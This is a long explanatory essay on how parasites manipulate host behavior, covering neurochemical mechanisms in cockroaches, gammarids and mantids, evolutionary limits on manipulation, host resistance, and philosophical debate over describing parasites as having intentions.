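Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior through downmodulation of brain central complex*, note that a stung cockroach loses spontaneous walking and escape running but can still fly, swim and turn itself over, so the venom does not weaken it in general. The venom reduces the signals from the head that start and sustain the circuits in the thorax that produce the stepping rhythm, but it does not affect those circuits directly.

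The venom may switch on the cockroach's ordinary daytime rest. *Do Quiescence and Wasp Venom-Induced Lethargy Share Common Neuronal Mechanisms in Cockroaches?* points out that resting and stung cockroaches look similar, but *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion* lists some differences. Stung cockroaches do not take up the usual resting posture, and they sometimes explore with their antennae. When startled, they jump on the spot but do not run.

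Researchers made the venom radioactive and found that about 80 percent of it goes into the brain, mostly in and around the central complex, which helps control movement. The other 20 percent goes into the subesophageal ganglion, the same cluster of nerve cells that a lancet fluke occupies in an ant. The wasp seems to search for this ganglion with its stinger. When researchers removed the ganglion beforehand, the head sting lasted an average of 196 seconds instead of 39.

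The same team injected venom into the ganglion of five unstung cockroaches. These cockroaches walked for an average of 0.1 minutes during the test, compared with 7.0 minutes for five that received salt solution. A local anesthetic in the ganglion also nearly stopped cockroaches from walking, which suggests that the venom works by quieting nerve cells there. In stung cockroaches, those cells fired about half as often as normal.

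The anesthetic result is hard to interpret because the drug also blocks signals from the brain that pass through the ganglion. Rana and colleagues therefore injected venom into the central complex and recorded its nerve cells for two hours. The cells became less active for about ten minutes, recovered for up to 25 minutes and then became quiet again. Nerve cells that carry signals from the head to the legs were also less active in stung cockroaches, so the venom probably reduces walking by acting in both places.

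The venom contains dopamine, which explains the grooming. *Parasitoid wasp venom manipulates host innate behavior via subtype-specific dopamine receptor activation* (Nordio, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) reports that unstung cockroaches groomed more after a drug that activates D1-like receptors, one of two families of dopamine receptor, was injected into the central complex. A different drug, which permanently disables both families, made cockroaches groom much less after a sting. Shielding the D1-like receptors from this drug beforehand kept sting-induced grooming normal, but shielding the other family did not. One type of signal can therefore start a whole routine of cleaning movements, though whether the grooming benefits the wasp is a separate question.

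An earlier experiment in the same laboratory restored walking. Stung cockroaches that received salt solution did not walk during a ten-minute test. Two hours after receiving chlordimeform, a drug that activates octopamine receptors, others spent 34 percent of the test walking. The effect wore off within four and a half hours. Injecting the drug into the brain also worked, but injecting it into the subesophageal ganglion did not. Drugs that activate dopamine receptors did not restore walking.

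This shows that a stung cockroach can still walk if it gets the right signal. It is weaker evidence that the venom works by depriving the brain of octopamine, whose levels the researchers did not measure. Unstung cockroaches walked for 16 percent of the test, half as much as the stung ones given chlordimeform. The drug may be a stimulant strong enough to overcome whatever the venom does.

Dopamine also affects how long the cockroach stays passive. When Nordio and colleagues disabled the dopamine receptors before the sting, cockroaches could run from a touch again within a day or two, instead of after five to seven days. But Borbor, Nordio and Libersat (2025) write in *Behavioral recovery profiling of cockroaches stung by the venomous wasp Ampulex compressa* that the cause of the longer-lasting loss of spontaneous walking is still unclear. They found that a second sting a month later caused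 less grooming than the first. The drug that activates D1-like receptors still worked normally then, so the lasting change must be elsewhere.

### Serotonin in crustaceans

The wasp injects its chemicals straight into the nervous system, whereas the larvae of thorny-headed worms act from outside it, in the body cavity of their crustacean hosts. Healthy gammarids, small freshwater crustaceans, avoid light. Those infected with *Pomphorhynchus laevis*, one of these worms, which needs a fish to eat its host, avoid light less or even move toward it. Staining also shows more serotonin in their brains, and the animals with the most staining are the most attracted to light.

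That correlation does not show that serotonin causes the attraction. The altered behavior might raise serotonin instead, just as an infected ant's stillness might raise its adenosine. Or infection might stress the animal and change both. The staining is also ambiguous, because nerve cells can contain more serotonin when they make more or release less. There also seems to be no simple rule across species. Helland-Riise, Vindas and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-encysting trematodes (Euhaplorchis californiensis) decrease raphe serotonergic activity in California killifish*, note that researchers have linked parasites with both raised and lowered serotonin activity.

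Injecting a chemical into healthy animals tests whether it can produce the behavior. Serotonin injections make uninfected gammarids seek light for a while. In *Modulatory effects of the serotonergic and histaminergic systems on reaction to light*, three drugs that block serotonin receptors prevented this effect, but two others did not. This suggests only some types of serotonin receptor are involved.

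*Multidimensionality in host manipulation mimicked by serotonin injection* compared the effects of serotonin and infection on six traits: activity, responses to light and gravity, attraction to other gammarids, use of hiding places and metabolic rate. Traits that infection changed a lot also tended to change a lot after a serotonin injection. This is good evidence that disturbing one chemical can alter many behaviors at once, so a worm would not need a separate molecule for each. But infected gammarids hide less, and Cozzarolo and Perrot-Minnot (2022) say in *Infection with an acanthocephalan helminth reduces anxiety-like behaviour in crustacean host* that serotonin does not reproduce this effect.

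These experiments show what serotonin can do in a healthy gammarid. To find out whether serotonin makes infected gammarids seek light, researchers would have to block it in infected animals and see whether they avoid light again. The 2013 review *Investigating candidate neuromodulatory systems* describes this kind of reversal as a missing step in research on manipulation. Researchers can also test whether the parasite's own molecule starts the process by knocking out a gene in the parasite and then restoring it, as Hoover and colleagues did with *egt*.

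Even if serotonin causes the attraction to light, the attraction may not help the worm much. In an experiment described in the review, uninfected gammarids given serotonin and fluoxetine, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin, became attracted to light, but fish did not eat more of them than of untreated ones. Yet in one river, infection with the related worm *P. tereticollis* was ten times as common among gammarids in the stomachs of bullheads, a small fish, as among living gammarids. If the worm causes that difference, it must do something besides changing the response to light.

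Reduced hiding may be part of it. Cozzarolo and Perrot-Minnot gave electric shocks to some of 926 gammarids and measured how long all of them spent under a shelter. Uninfected gammarids generally hid more after shocks. Those with mature *P. tereticollis* larvae did not, although they flicked their tails during the shocks, so they evidently felt them. Electric shocks have nothing to do with fish, so the worm seems to dampen a general anxiety-like response. As with boldness in rodents, such a broad effect can still help the parasite.

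### Killing the worm but not its host

Another way to test a proposed cause is to remove the parasite. Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset (2024), in *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*, did this with *Polymorphus minutus*, a thorny-headed worm that has to get into a bird. Infected gammarids stay higher in the water than uninfected ones, which usually keep near the bottom. The larva is bright orange and visible through the host's translucent shell, so the researchers could aim a laser at it. They killed 84 of the 110 larvae they treated, and used the hosts of the 26 survivors to check whether the laser alone affected behavior.

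One to two months later, a long time for an animal that lives eight to ten months, gammarids with dead worms still stayed as high in the water as those with live ones. But the lactate in their brains had fallen to the level in uninfected gammarids. Earlier work had suggested that raised lactate causes the upward movement. If it does, it probably triggers a lasting change and is not needed afterward. Comparing infected and uninfected animals could not have revealed this, because high lactate and high position occur together while the worm is alive.

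The change in behavior outlasted the parasite, as it did in Ingram's mice. A drug given late in an infection might therefore fail to restore normal behavior even if it blocked the chemical that first caused the change.

### Through the immune system

*Lessons in Mind Control* (2017), a critical review of research on mechanisms, doubts that a worm could release enough serotonin to make a gammarid seek light. A small parasite might instead cause the host to change its own brain chemistry. The biologist Shelley Adamo has proposed that many parasites do this through the host's immune system.

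Immune systems affect behavior. When a vertebrate is ill, its immune cells release signaling proteins called cytokines, which act on the brain and make the animal rest, avoid company and lose interest in mating. This saves energy for recovery. A parasite has to interfere with immune signals, or the host may destroy it. In Adamo's account, the molecules that parasites use to survive can therefore change the host's behavior, even if those molecules never enter the brain.

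One possible case is the tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar that carries larvae of the wasp *Cotesia congregata*. The caterpillar stops feeding and moving around the time the larvae come out through its skin, when it might otherwise eat them. The larvae interfere with the removal of octopamine, which insects also use in their response to infection. Octopamine then builds up in the caterpillar's blood, and the caterpillar becomes unable to swallow. But *Lessons in Mind Control* notes that nobody has identified what the larvae do to cause this. The review suggests that they release something like the venom of adult wasps, in which case the immune system may have little to do with it.

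The evidence from gammarids is also mixed. Earlier research found that thorny-headed worms reduce the activity of phenoloxidase, an enzyme that helps crustaceans enclose and kill invaders, and that serotonin then rises, which would fit Adamo's account well. But when Perrot-Minnot and colleagues measured the enzyme during the laser experiment, it was more active in gammarids with live worms than in uninfected ones. An earlier study had found the opposite in the same two species from the same place. The team suggests that the worms may suppress the enzyme only when young.

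For vertebrates, *Lessons in Mind Control* calls the immune explanation "theoretical at best". Infection often changes both cytokines and behavior, but no study the paper reviewed had traced the whole route from a parasite's molecule, through a cytokine, to a behavior that helps the parasite.

### How a side effect can become an adaptation

The immune route still helps explain how manipulation could begin. Suppose a worm larva releases a substance that protects it from a gammarid's immune system but also disturbs the gammarid's serotonin, so that the gammarid hides a little less. At this stage, the reduced hiding is a by-product, since selection favors the substance only because it keeps the larva alive.

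But fish now eat more of these gammarids. Worms that release slightly more of the substance than they need for protection may leave more descendants, as long as the benefit of reaching a fish outweighs the harm from releasing more. Once selection favors the larger amount because of its effect on hiding, the change in hiding caused by the extra amount is manipulation. The worm needs no new molecule or route into the brain. One substance can therefore be partly an immune defense and partly a means of manipulation.

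Selection can also change when the substance acts, since a worm does better if its host keeps hiding until the larva can infect a fish. Cozzarolo and Perrot-Minnot found that, without shocks, gammarids carrying only immature larvae hid more than those carrying mature ones. *Parasitic manipulation and neuroinflammation* describes similar timing in a fluke that forms cysts in the brain of another gammarid. The host's behavior changes only after a few weeks, when the larvae can infect birds. The paper suggests the brain's defenses against the cysts help cause the change.

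Late onset alone is weak evidence of selection, because an older larva is bigger and has had longer to release harmful substances. A change in the direction of the effect is harder to explain this way. Cozzarolo and Perrot-Minnot cite an experiment in which gammarids with immature *P. laevis* larvae hid more than uninfected ones, and predators ate fewer of them. Mature larvae did not have this effect. The extra hiding might be the host's own response to being ill, but a steadily growing dose of one harmful substance is unlikely to make hosts safer at first and more vulnerable later.

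There is also unusually good evidence that the later change helps thorny-headed worms. *Hooking the scientific community on thorny-headed worms* reports that, in at least five species, suitable predators eat more infected hosts once the larvae are mature.

### Genes that may have come from the host

A parasite can also affect a host with proteins that resemble the host's own or, like the rabies glycoprotein, another substance that acts on the host's receptors. A parasite could quickly get such a protein by copying a gene from the host. Baculoviruses probably acquired *ptp*, the gene that makes caterpillars restless, from a moth or butterfly. Such movement of genes between species without reproduction, called horizontal gene transfer, is common in bacteria but rare between animals.

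In 2023, a team led by Tappei Mishina reported what would be by far the largest case of gene transfer between animals. According to RIKEN's *Stolen genes allow parasitic control of behavior* (2023), the team measured gene activity in *Chordodes* hairworms before, during and after they manipulated their mantids. During manipulation, more than 3,000 of the worms' genes became more active and 1,500 became less active. Over 1,400 genes closely matched mantid genes, including some involved in neuromodulation, attraction to light and daily rhythms. Hairworms that live in other hosts either lacked these genes or had very different versions.

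Gene activity in the infected mantids' brains, by contrast, looked the same as in uninfected mantids. Mishina's team concluded that the worms make their own proteins for manipulating the host's nervous system. The result fits that idea, but a signal can change how nerve cells fire without changing which genes are active, so the result is weak evidence about where the worms' genes came from.

A more basic objection is that some of the genes may not belong to the worms. The team had sequenced RNA, the working copies that cells make of active genes, from worms that had grown inside mantids. Etienne Danchin, a biologist who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *How a Parasitic Worm Forces Praying Mantises to Drown Themselves* that some of this RNA could be contamination from the host. Julie Dunning Hotopp, a microbiologist, advised reserving judgment until a whole genome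 showed which sequences came from which animal.

Contamination could also explain why hairworms from other hosts lack the mantid-like genes, since those worms did not grow in mantids. It less easily explains why the genes were most active during manipulation, unless the samples from that stage contained more mantid tissue. The best way to rule out contamination is to find the genes in the worm's own DNA, on the same continuous stretch as genes that clearly belong to a hairworm. Takuya Sato, the study's senior author, said the team planned to examine the genomes of both animals.

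Finding the genes there would show that the worm has them, but not that they send mantids into water. Researchers would still have to switch off one or more of them in a living worm and see whether its host mantid was still attracted to polarized light.

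## Host resistance and the limits it sets

Most of the ways parasites change behavior depend on the host's own receptors, hormones and biological clocks. Hosts could in principle evolve versions that parasites affect less. Judging by the fossil leaves, ants have probably had 48 million years to do so, but infected ants still bite leaves.

### Why rare parasites are hard to escape

One reason is that few hosts ever meet the parasite. Suppose that 1 percent of hosts do, and that those hosts leave no offspring. Suppose also that a mutation gives full resistance but slightly harms every host that carries it, perhaps by dulling a receptor that healthy animals need. Let *q* be the share of hosts that meet the parasite and *c* the share of offspring that resistance costs. Compared with a healthy host that lacks the mutation, the average number of offspring is

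1 − *q* = 0.99 without resistance, and 1 − *c* with it

so selection favors resistance only if *c* is smaller than *q*. Full protection is worth about 1 percent here. A mutation that cost 2 percent would die out, even though it saved every host that met the parasite.

The parasite has far more at stake than the host, because a hairworm whose cricket stays on dry land leaves no offspring. Dawkins called this imbalance the rare-enemy effect.

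The imbalance also affects how fast each side can evolve. If resistance reduced host fitness by only 0.2 percent, selection would favor it, but it would take about 860 host generations to spread from one host in a thousand to half the population. A parasite variant that doubled its transmission would spread that much in about ten parasite generations. Resistance might also stop spreading before the parasite disappeared. As more hosts resisted, the parasite would become rarer, and once fewer than 0.2 percent of hosts encountered it, resistance would do hosts more harm than good.

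This argument applies less well to common parasites such as *Toxoplasma*, which infected about 35 percent of the rats in one of Webster's enclosures. Even when a parasite is common, resisting manipulation benefits a host only to the extent that manipulation would reduce its number of offspring. That reduction may be small if most infected rats breed before a cat catches them.

### Breeding for resistance

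Some hosts seem to have evolved partial resistance. In *Behavior out of control*, Hafer-Hahmann (2019) cites a comparison of gammarids in which thorny-headed worms had less effect on the behavior of hosts whose populations had a history with the worms. She also cites a study of a virus that makes a parasitoid wasp lay eggs in hosts that already contain a parasitoid, which helps the virus spread. The wasps inherit differences in how strongly the virus affects them.

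Hafer-Hahmann tried to breed resistance in copepods, tiny crustaceans that carry the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*. The worm must pass from a copepod to a stickleback, a small fish, and then to a fish-eating bird. While the worm is too young to infect a fish, it makes the copepod less active and so harder for fish to catch. Later the copepod becomes more active again.

Hafer-Hahmann dropped the copepods' container by 3 millimeters to imitate a failed attack by a predator, then measured how much they moved. The measure of manipulation was the increase in movement between the early and late stages of infection. Males with the largest increases fathered the susceptible lines, males with the smallest fathered the resistant lines, and randomly chosen males fathered the control lines.

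Over three generations, infected copepods in the susceptible lines showed a larger increase in activity than those in the resistant lines, though neither differed clearly from the controls. But the susceptible copepods also tended to be more active in general, so selection seems to have changed the copepods' overall activity more than their response to the worm. Lower activity may make a copepod safer when it is infected, but it also limits how active the copepod is when healthy.

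In a similar experiment on the worm, selection changed the strength of manipulation within a few generations. The rare-enemy effect can't explain why the copepods responded less to selection, because every male that Hafer-Hahmann selected was infected. The copepods may have had little inherited variation in resistance. Their experiment was also short, and selecting only the males made selection weaker.

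### A fungus that ant colonies can afford

Ants can defend themselves as a group. They groom spores off each other and use antimicrobial secretions. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* describes how ants sacrifice colony members whose infections could spread.

Solá Gracia, de Bekker and colleagues (2018) looked for such defenses against *Ophiocordyceps* in *Within the fortress*. They set up six groups of 35 carpenter ants. In each group, they injected ten ants with the fungus and ten with growth medium alone, and left the other fifteen untreated. In 585 hours of observation, no ant attacked an infected nestmate. On the sixth day, infected ants did not spend significantly less time sharing food than the others. They stayed nearer the entrance than untreated ants, but their nestmates don't seem to have driven them there.

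The researchers think that the colony does not detect the fungus, but the ants could notice it and not react. Mold overgrew the dead ants, so the team could not confirm the infections by checking for fungus growing out of the bodies. However, the injected ants died at a much higher rate than the others.

A colony would gain little by attacking these ants, because the fungus does not spread inside the nest. In *Long-Term Disease Dynamics for a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies*, Loreto, Elliot and colleagues (2014) placed 28 ants freshly killed by a Brazilian species of the fungus in nest material, 14 with live ants and 14 without. The live ants removed 9 of the 14 bodies placed with them. But none of the 28 fungi grew a normal stalk, even where no live ants could interfere.

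The team found 17 colonies in the surrounding forest, and all had infected dead ants nearby. Around the four colonies they mapped, an average of 14.5 new bodies per colony appeared each month for six months. None of the four collapsed during the 20-month study. The fungus is therefore a common enemy of ant colonies but does each one little harm. Workers normally leave reproduction to the queen, so selection depends on how much the colony's reproduction suffers, and a large colony can lose some workers without much effect. The workers at risk are the foragers, which Solá Gracia and colleagues put at roughly 30 percent of the colony.

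Other fungi keep the losses down by attacking *Ophiocordyceps* itself. Andersen, Ferrari and colleagues (2012), in *Disease Dynamics in a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies*, examined 432 dead ants around five colonies of the same Brazilian ant. On 55 percent of the bodies, another fungus had attacked *Ophiocordyceps* and stopped it from reproducing. Only 6.5 percent carried a mature fungus that was still free of attackers, and when the researchers kept 31 mature ones in very humid air, 13 released spores. Applying that fraction to the forest gives

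432 × 0.065 × 13/31 ≈ 12

bodies capable of infecting an ant at any one time, out of 432.

The fungus's narrow host range adds to the problem, because a forager of the right species has to come across a fragile spore before the spore dies. Andersen and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to their counts and estimated that the number of bodies would grow by a factor of 1.07 per time step. That is barely above the 1 needed to keep the number steady, so the fungus may only just replace itself despite its elaborate effects on its host.

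### When resisting costs more than going along

A host may also keep contributing to the behavior because resisting would leave it worse off. According to the mafia hypothesis, this happens when the parasite punishes resistance. Biologists developed the idea for cuckoos and other birds that lay their eggs in other species' nests. If a cuckoo wrecks nests from which its egg has disappeared, the nest owners may do better to raise the cuckoo chick.

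Suppose, using invented figures, that a pair that accepts the cuckoo's egg raises two of its own four chicks. A pair that throws the egg out raises all four if the cuckoo does nothing and none if it retaliates. If the chance of retaliation is *r*, a pair that throws the egg out raises 4(1 − *r*) chicks on average, so accepting the egg is better whenever *r* is above one-half.

Field studies of great spotted cuckoos and brown-headed cowbirds support the hypothesis for birds. There seems to be no comparable evidence for a parasite that changes behavior from inside its host. For the hypothesis to apply to such a parasite, it would have to do more harm to hosts that resist, and hosts that comply would need some chance of reproducing afterward. A cricket has that chance because it can live for months after losing its hairworm if it doesn't drown, but a gammarid eaten by a fish does not. Researchers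 could keep some infected crickets away from water and see whether they suffer more harm than those allowed to reach it. They would also have to show that any extra harm was a response to resistance, since a large worm might do more damage by staying inside longer.

The compensation hypothesis, which does not require punishment, proposes that infected hosts may make up for the harm infection does, such as by feeding more to replace lost energy or mating earlier because they are likely to die soon. Either response can help a parasite, since a hungry host takes more risks and mating brings the parasite into contact with new hosts. Selection cannot easily remove the response, because an animal that stayed hidden while a worm used up its energy might starve.

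Sticklebacks provide some evidence for this. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, gave fish two parasites whose interests could conflict, to separate direct control of behavior from the effects of hunger. A parasite takes energy from its host, which can make the host hungry whether or not boldness would help the parasite. The results favored hunger as the explanation, as did another experiment with hungry and well-fed fish.

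Compensation is therefore the better supported of the two ideas for parasites inside their hosts, but it doesn't explain every case. Hairworms, for example, do not seem to send crickets into water by making them thirsty. Evidence that a host is responding to hunger also doesn't show that selection favored the parasite for causing that hunger. The boldness of infected fish is a by-product unless selection has favored worms that take more energy than they need because hungry fish are eaten more often.

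### Parasites with conflicting needs

Another parasite in the same host can also prevent manipulation. Two worms may need different predators to eat their host, or one may be ready to leave while the other is still too young. In the second case, *Cooperation and conflict in host manipulation* predicts that the younger parasite will win, because it dies if a predator eats the host too early, while the older one loses only time by waiting.

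The opposite happened when Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, infected copepods with one *Schistocephalus* larva and then another a week later. For several days the older larva could infect a fish and the younger one could not. A young larva alone made copepods much less active, but it had no detectable effect when an older one was present. Two young larvae had no detectable effect either, although together they were about as large as the older one. Each of these comparisons involved fewer than 30 copepods with mixed infections, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

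Hafer and Milinski suggest that the older larva may cancel the younger one's effect with the same mechanism that ends its own early effect on the copepod. Younger larvae may be under little selection to resist this. If a fish usually eats the copepod before the younger larva matures, a resistant larva would rarely survive to pass on its resistance.

Parasites of different species can interfere with each other too. In *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* (2016), the same two biologists combined the tapeworm with a roundworm, *Camallanus lacustris*, that also passes from copepods to fish. A roundworm ready to leave the copepod canceled the effect of a young tapeworm completely, but a tapeworm ready to leave canceled the effect of a young roundworm only partly.

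These results fit Hafer-Hahmann's later analysis of 207 studies. Hosts with both mature and immature worms changed by an average of 0.74 standard deviations in the direction that makes them easier to catch, compared with 0.72 for hosts with only mature worms and 0.08 for hosts with only immature ones. The figure for mixed infections comes from just 11 studies. Hafer (2016) argues in *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* that such conflicts may be common because many animals carry several parasites, including some that do not manipulate the host but still benefit from certain host behavior. However, few wild copepods have even one *Schistocephalus*, so this particular conflict must be unusual outside the laboratory.

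### Where manipulation should be weak

Manipulation is worth little to a parasite that would reach its next host anyway. If the right predator already eats 80 percent of hosts, even perfect manipulation can raise transmission by a factor of only 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the predator eats 5 percent, the limit is a factor of 20. Now suppose that manipulation uses up energy, so that a parasite that does it has 30 percent fewer offspring once it arrives (again, all invented figures). The most it could achieve in the two cases is

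1.25 × 0.7 ≈ 0.88 and 20 × 0.7 = 14

times the offspring of a parasite that leaves its host alone. Selection would act against manipulation in the first case and could strongly favor it in the second. Manipulation should also be weak where most of the extra deaths would be due to the wrong predators, or where hosts meet the parasite often, lose many offspring to it and can resist cheaply.

There is little evidence yet for these predictions. Hafer-Hahmann cites one study in which thorny-headed worms tended to manipulate gammarids less where there were more fish. But across the 207 studies, the strength of manipulation had no clear link to any ecological factor analyzed. Those factors included host size and lifespan, which are poor measures of how many hosts the right predator eats in a given place.

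It is just as uncertain how much energy manipulation takes from the parasite. Modelers usually assume that it takes some, but in Hafer-Hahmann's analysis, worms with stronger effects on their hosts did not clearly grow into smaller adults. A real trade-off between manipulation and growth could be hard to see this way, because a well-fed worm might both grow large and manipulate strongly.

Published studies probably overstate manipulation, since Hafer-Hahmann found strong signs of the publication bias that Poulin had suspected. Less precise studies of mature worms reported larger effects. The average effect of mature worms was 0.47 standard deviations in hosts that researchers had infected and 0.85 in hosts that were already infected when collected, though it was unclear whether separating the two groups improved the statistical model. Biologists also tend to study the parasites with the most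 dramatic effects, so unstudied parasites may well manipulate their hosts less.

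## Describing parasites as if they had intentions

Biologists write that two worms in one host "disagree", or that a cuckoo punishes birds for throwing out its egg. None of them mean this literally, but the habit still makes many biologists uneasy. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) reports a common suspicion that talk of goals introduces the idea of an overall plan in nature, or even of a designer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such talk, and one of his favorite examples was the lancet fluke.

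### Three ways to predict an infected ant

Dennett distinguished three "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do. He usually explained them with a chess-playing computer, but they also apply to an ant with a lancet fluke in its head.

From the physical stance, we make predictions using the laws of nature and "the actual state of the particular system", as Dennett puts it in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*. For the ant, this would mean calculating what the molecules in its body will do next, which may be possible in principle but not in practice.

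From the design stance, we skip most of the physics and assume that a thing will work as designed. Without looking at its gears, we can predict that a clock showing 4:45 will show 5:00 in 15 minutes. For the ant, natural selection takes the place of a designer. If we know that infected ants bite onto plants when it is cool and let go when it is warm, we can predict what one will do at 10 degrees without knowing the chemistry.

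The intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, quotes Dennett's instructions, which are to work out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Suppose the fluke wants to get into a deer, and believes that deer graze in the cool hours and that midday heat could kill it. Then it should keep the ant on the plant while the air is cool and release the ant when the day gets hot.

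Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but requires more assumptions. A prediction from the design stance fails if the system is broken or if we have misunderstood how it works. A prediction from the intentional stance can fail even when the system is working normally, because it may not do what a rational agent would do.

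We also have to choose which agent to attribute the goal to. In *The Evolution of Culture*, Dennett describes an ant climbing a stalk of grass and says that asking what good this does the ant is "the wrong question", because only the fluke benefits. But the particular fluke in the ant's head does not. In a note, Dennett compares it to a kamikaze pilot, since it dies without reproducing while its near-clones elsewhere in the ant get into the sheep. According to Kuziel (2010), in *Parasitic Behaviors of the Lancet Liver Fluke*, the larvae migrate toward the head, and once one settles in the subesophageal ganglion, the others turn back. If researchers prevent any larva from settling there, the larvae do not turn back. A larva that wanted to survive would let another settle there, so the behavior makes more sense if we attribute the goal to the genes the larvae share.

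### Reasons that nobody has

The fluke's effect on the ant has a reason, in the sense that it serves a purpose, but no ant, fluke or deer has ever thought of that reason. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), he describes the fluke as "clueless" but its rationale as "unmistakable".

People also do things for reasons they don't have in mind. Dennett gives the example of a sweet tooth. Natural selection presumably favored a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but people buy cake because they like it, not because they are trying to have more descendants.

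It can be hard to tell whether an animal has the reason for its behavior in mind. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, discusses birds that feign a broken wing, which draws predators away from their young. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha describes later research by Carolyn Ristau, who found that piping plovers adjust this display closely to where a predator is and how it moves. She concluded that the plover wants to lead the predator away. A lancet fluke does not seem to keep track of deer in any comparable way.

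*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015) calls the idea an "unhelpful reification", meaning that it turns an abstraction into a thing. The objection has some force, because if we already know that flukes with a certain effect on ants left more descendants, and why, adding that a rationale exists doesn't help us predict anything further. The term is still a useful summary of the facts that mattered to selection. For example, if the deer in some forest grazed at noon, the rationale for letting go in warm weather would be weaker there, and selection might favor flukes that responded differently to temperature.

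### Shorthand, paranoia and unity of purpose

Dawkins made this way of talking famous with *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which describes genes as having interests and pursuing strategies. He meant it as shorthand that biologists could translate into literal terms. "The fluke's genes want a deer to eat the ant", for example, means "gene variants that made deer more likely to eat the ant left more copies than variants that didn't". Some readers took the shorthand literally. Veit reports that Dawkins came to regret the title and complained about critics who "prefer to read a book by title only".

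The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that people can keep the shorthand under control. In a passage quoted by Veit, he grants it "real heuristic power in some contexts" but calls it "something of a trap". He borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from the biologist Richard Francis for the tendency to explain every evolutionary outcome by reasons, plots and strategies. In another passage, quoted in *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013), he describes the appeal of stories about "hidden agents, often small, pursuing agendas that cross-cut or oppose our own interests". His examples include demons and selfish genes.

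Psychologists have evidence that people see agents too readily. In a 1944 experiment that Veit describes, adults watched an animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a square, and attributed intentions to the shapes. It is even more tempting to attribute intentions to parasites, because they are small and hidden and their spread often harms the host. Poulin complained that biologists relied on intuition when they called so many symptoms adaptive, and this temptation may be part of the reason.

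Dennett was not persuaded. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), which collects reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book and his replies to them, Dennett says he expected "a parade of Bad Examples" of biologists misled by this thinking, and found none. He also points out that Godfrey-Smith uses similar language himself.

Godfrey-Smith replied with a theoretical case in which two gene variants, A and B, each make a microbe release a chemical that helps its neighbor, and a microbe with both variants dies. Carriers of A live next to carriers of B, and microbes with neither variant live next to each other. If releasing the chemical lowers a microbe's fitness by 1 unit and receiving it raises fitness by 3 (invented figures), each carrier gains 2 and the other microbes gain nothing. Both variants spread, although carriers of A never help each other. Someone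 who assumed that a helpful gene must be helping copies of itself would wrongly expect the helping to disappear.

Veit gives a laboratory example. Some *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of a liquid, where they get more oxygen. Mutants that make no glue also get the oxygen, and as they multiply the mat collapses. Biologists called these mutants "cheats", which made them sound like a problem for the group to solve. But the mutants can also leave the mat and help start new ones. In an experiment, groups whose life cycle included the cheats did better than groups from which the researchers removed them. Veit thinks the word made it harder to see that the mutants might help the group. He admits, though, that the mistake may have been calling these cells cheats, rather than thinking of cells as agents at all.

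In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha tries to specify when such thinking is legitimate by separating the products of natural selection from the process. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha accepts treating an evolved organism as an agent but thinks that treating selection itself as one often causes confusion. "Mother Nature", for example, suggests something that aims at ever better organisms, which selection does not do.

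Okasha's main condition for treating an organism as an agent is "unity of purpose", which means that the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. An ant infected with lancet flukes fails this test. Its foraging serves its own colony while its biting serves the flukes, and, as Okasha puts it, "It is as if the ant is simultaneously pursuing two incompatible goals." A biologist who asked what the ant was trying to achieve would be confused, but we can still ask this about the flukes, as long as we count the larva in the head together with its near-clones.

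Wilson objects that people have conflicting motives too, and we still treat them as agents. If unity comes in degrees, it is unclear how much an organism needs to count as an agent. This makes Okasha's condition less useful for borderline cases, but it still clearly applies to an ant that risks its life for a fluke.

### Protecting the host until the parasite is ready

Treating a parasite as an agent can also produce a prediction. Suppose a tapeworm in a copepod wants to live in a fish. A young larva dies if a fish eats the copepod, so it should make the copepod harder to catch. Once the larva can survive in a fish, it should make the copepod easier to catch. Biologists call the early effect "predation suppression". *A parasite's modification of host behavior reduces predation on its host* applies the same reasoning to predators in which the parasite could never complete its life cycle.

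The benefit of early protection could be large. Suppose that a larva needs 11 days to mature and that fish eat 5 percent of copepods a day. If the larva could halve that risk, its chance of lasting until it was mature would rise from

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 to 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.76

or by a third. If fish ate only one copepod in a thousand each day, the same protection would raise the chance by about half a percent. (The rates are invented, and the calculation ignores other causes of death.)

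The roundworm *Camallanus lacustris* can infect a fish only after about 11 days in a copepod. Hafer and Milinski found that infected copepods were less active than uninfected ones from 2 to 10 days after infection (*p* < 0.02). Infected copepods also waited longer before moving again after a simulated attack, most clearly 4 to 8 days after infection (*p* < 0.001). Sticklebacks tend to eat more of the copepods that move more, so the change probably protects the worm.

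The tapeworm *Schistocephalus* likewise protects its copepod host until the worm is ready to infect a fish, then exposes the copepod to predation. In the experiment that Cozzarolo and Perrot-Minnot cite, immature thorny-headed worms also protected gammarids from predators. However, *Hooking the scientific community on thorny-headed worms* notes that research on how these worms exploit their hosts relies on a few species.

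The same reasoning works for malaria, which spreads without a predator eating the host. A mosquito risks death whenever it feeds, and the parasite inside gains nothing from that risk until it is ready to infect someone. *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* mentions that mosquitoes carrying malaria parasites at this early stage feed less persistently.

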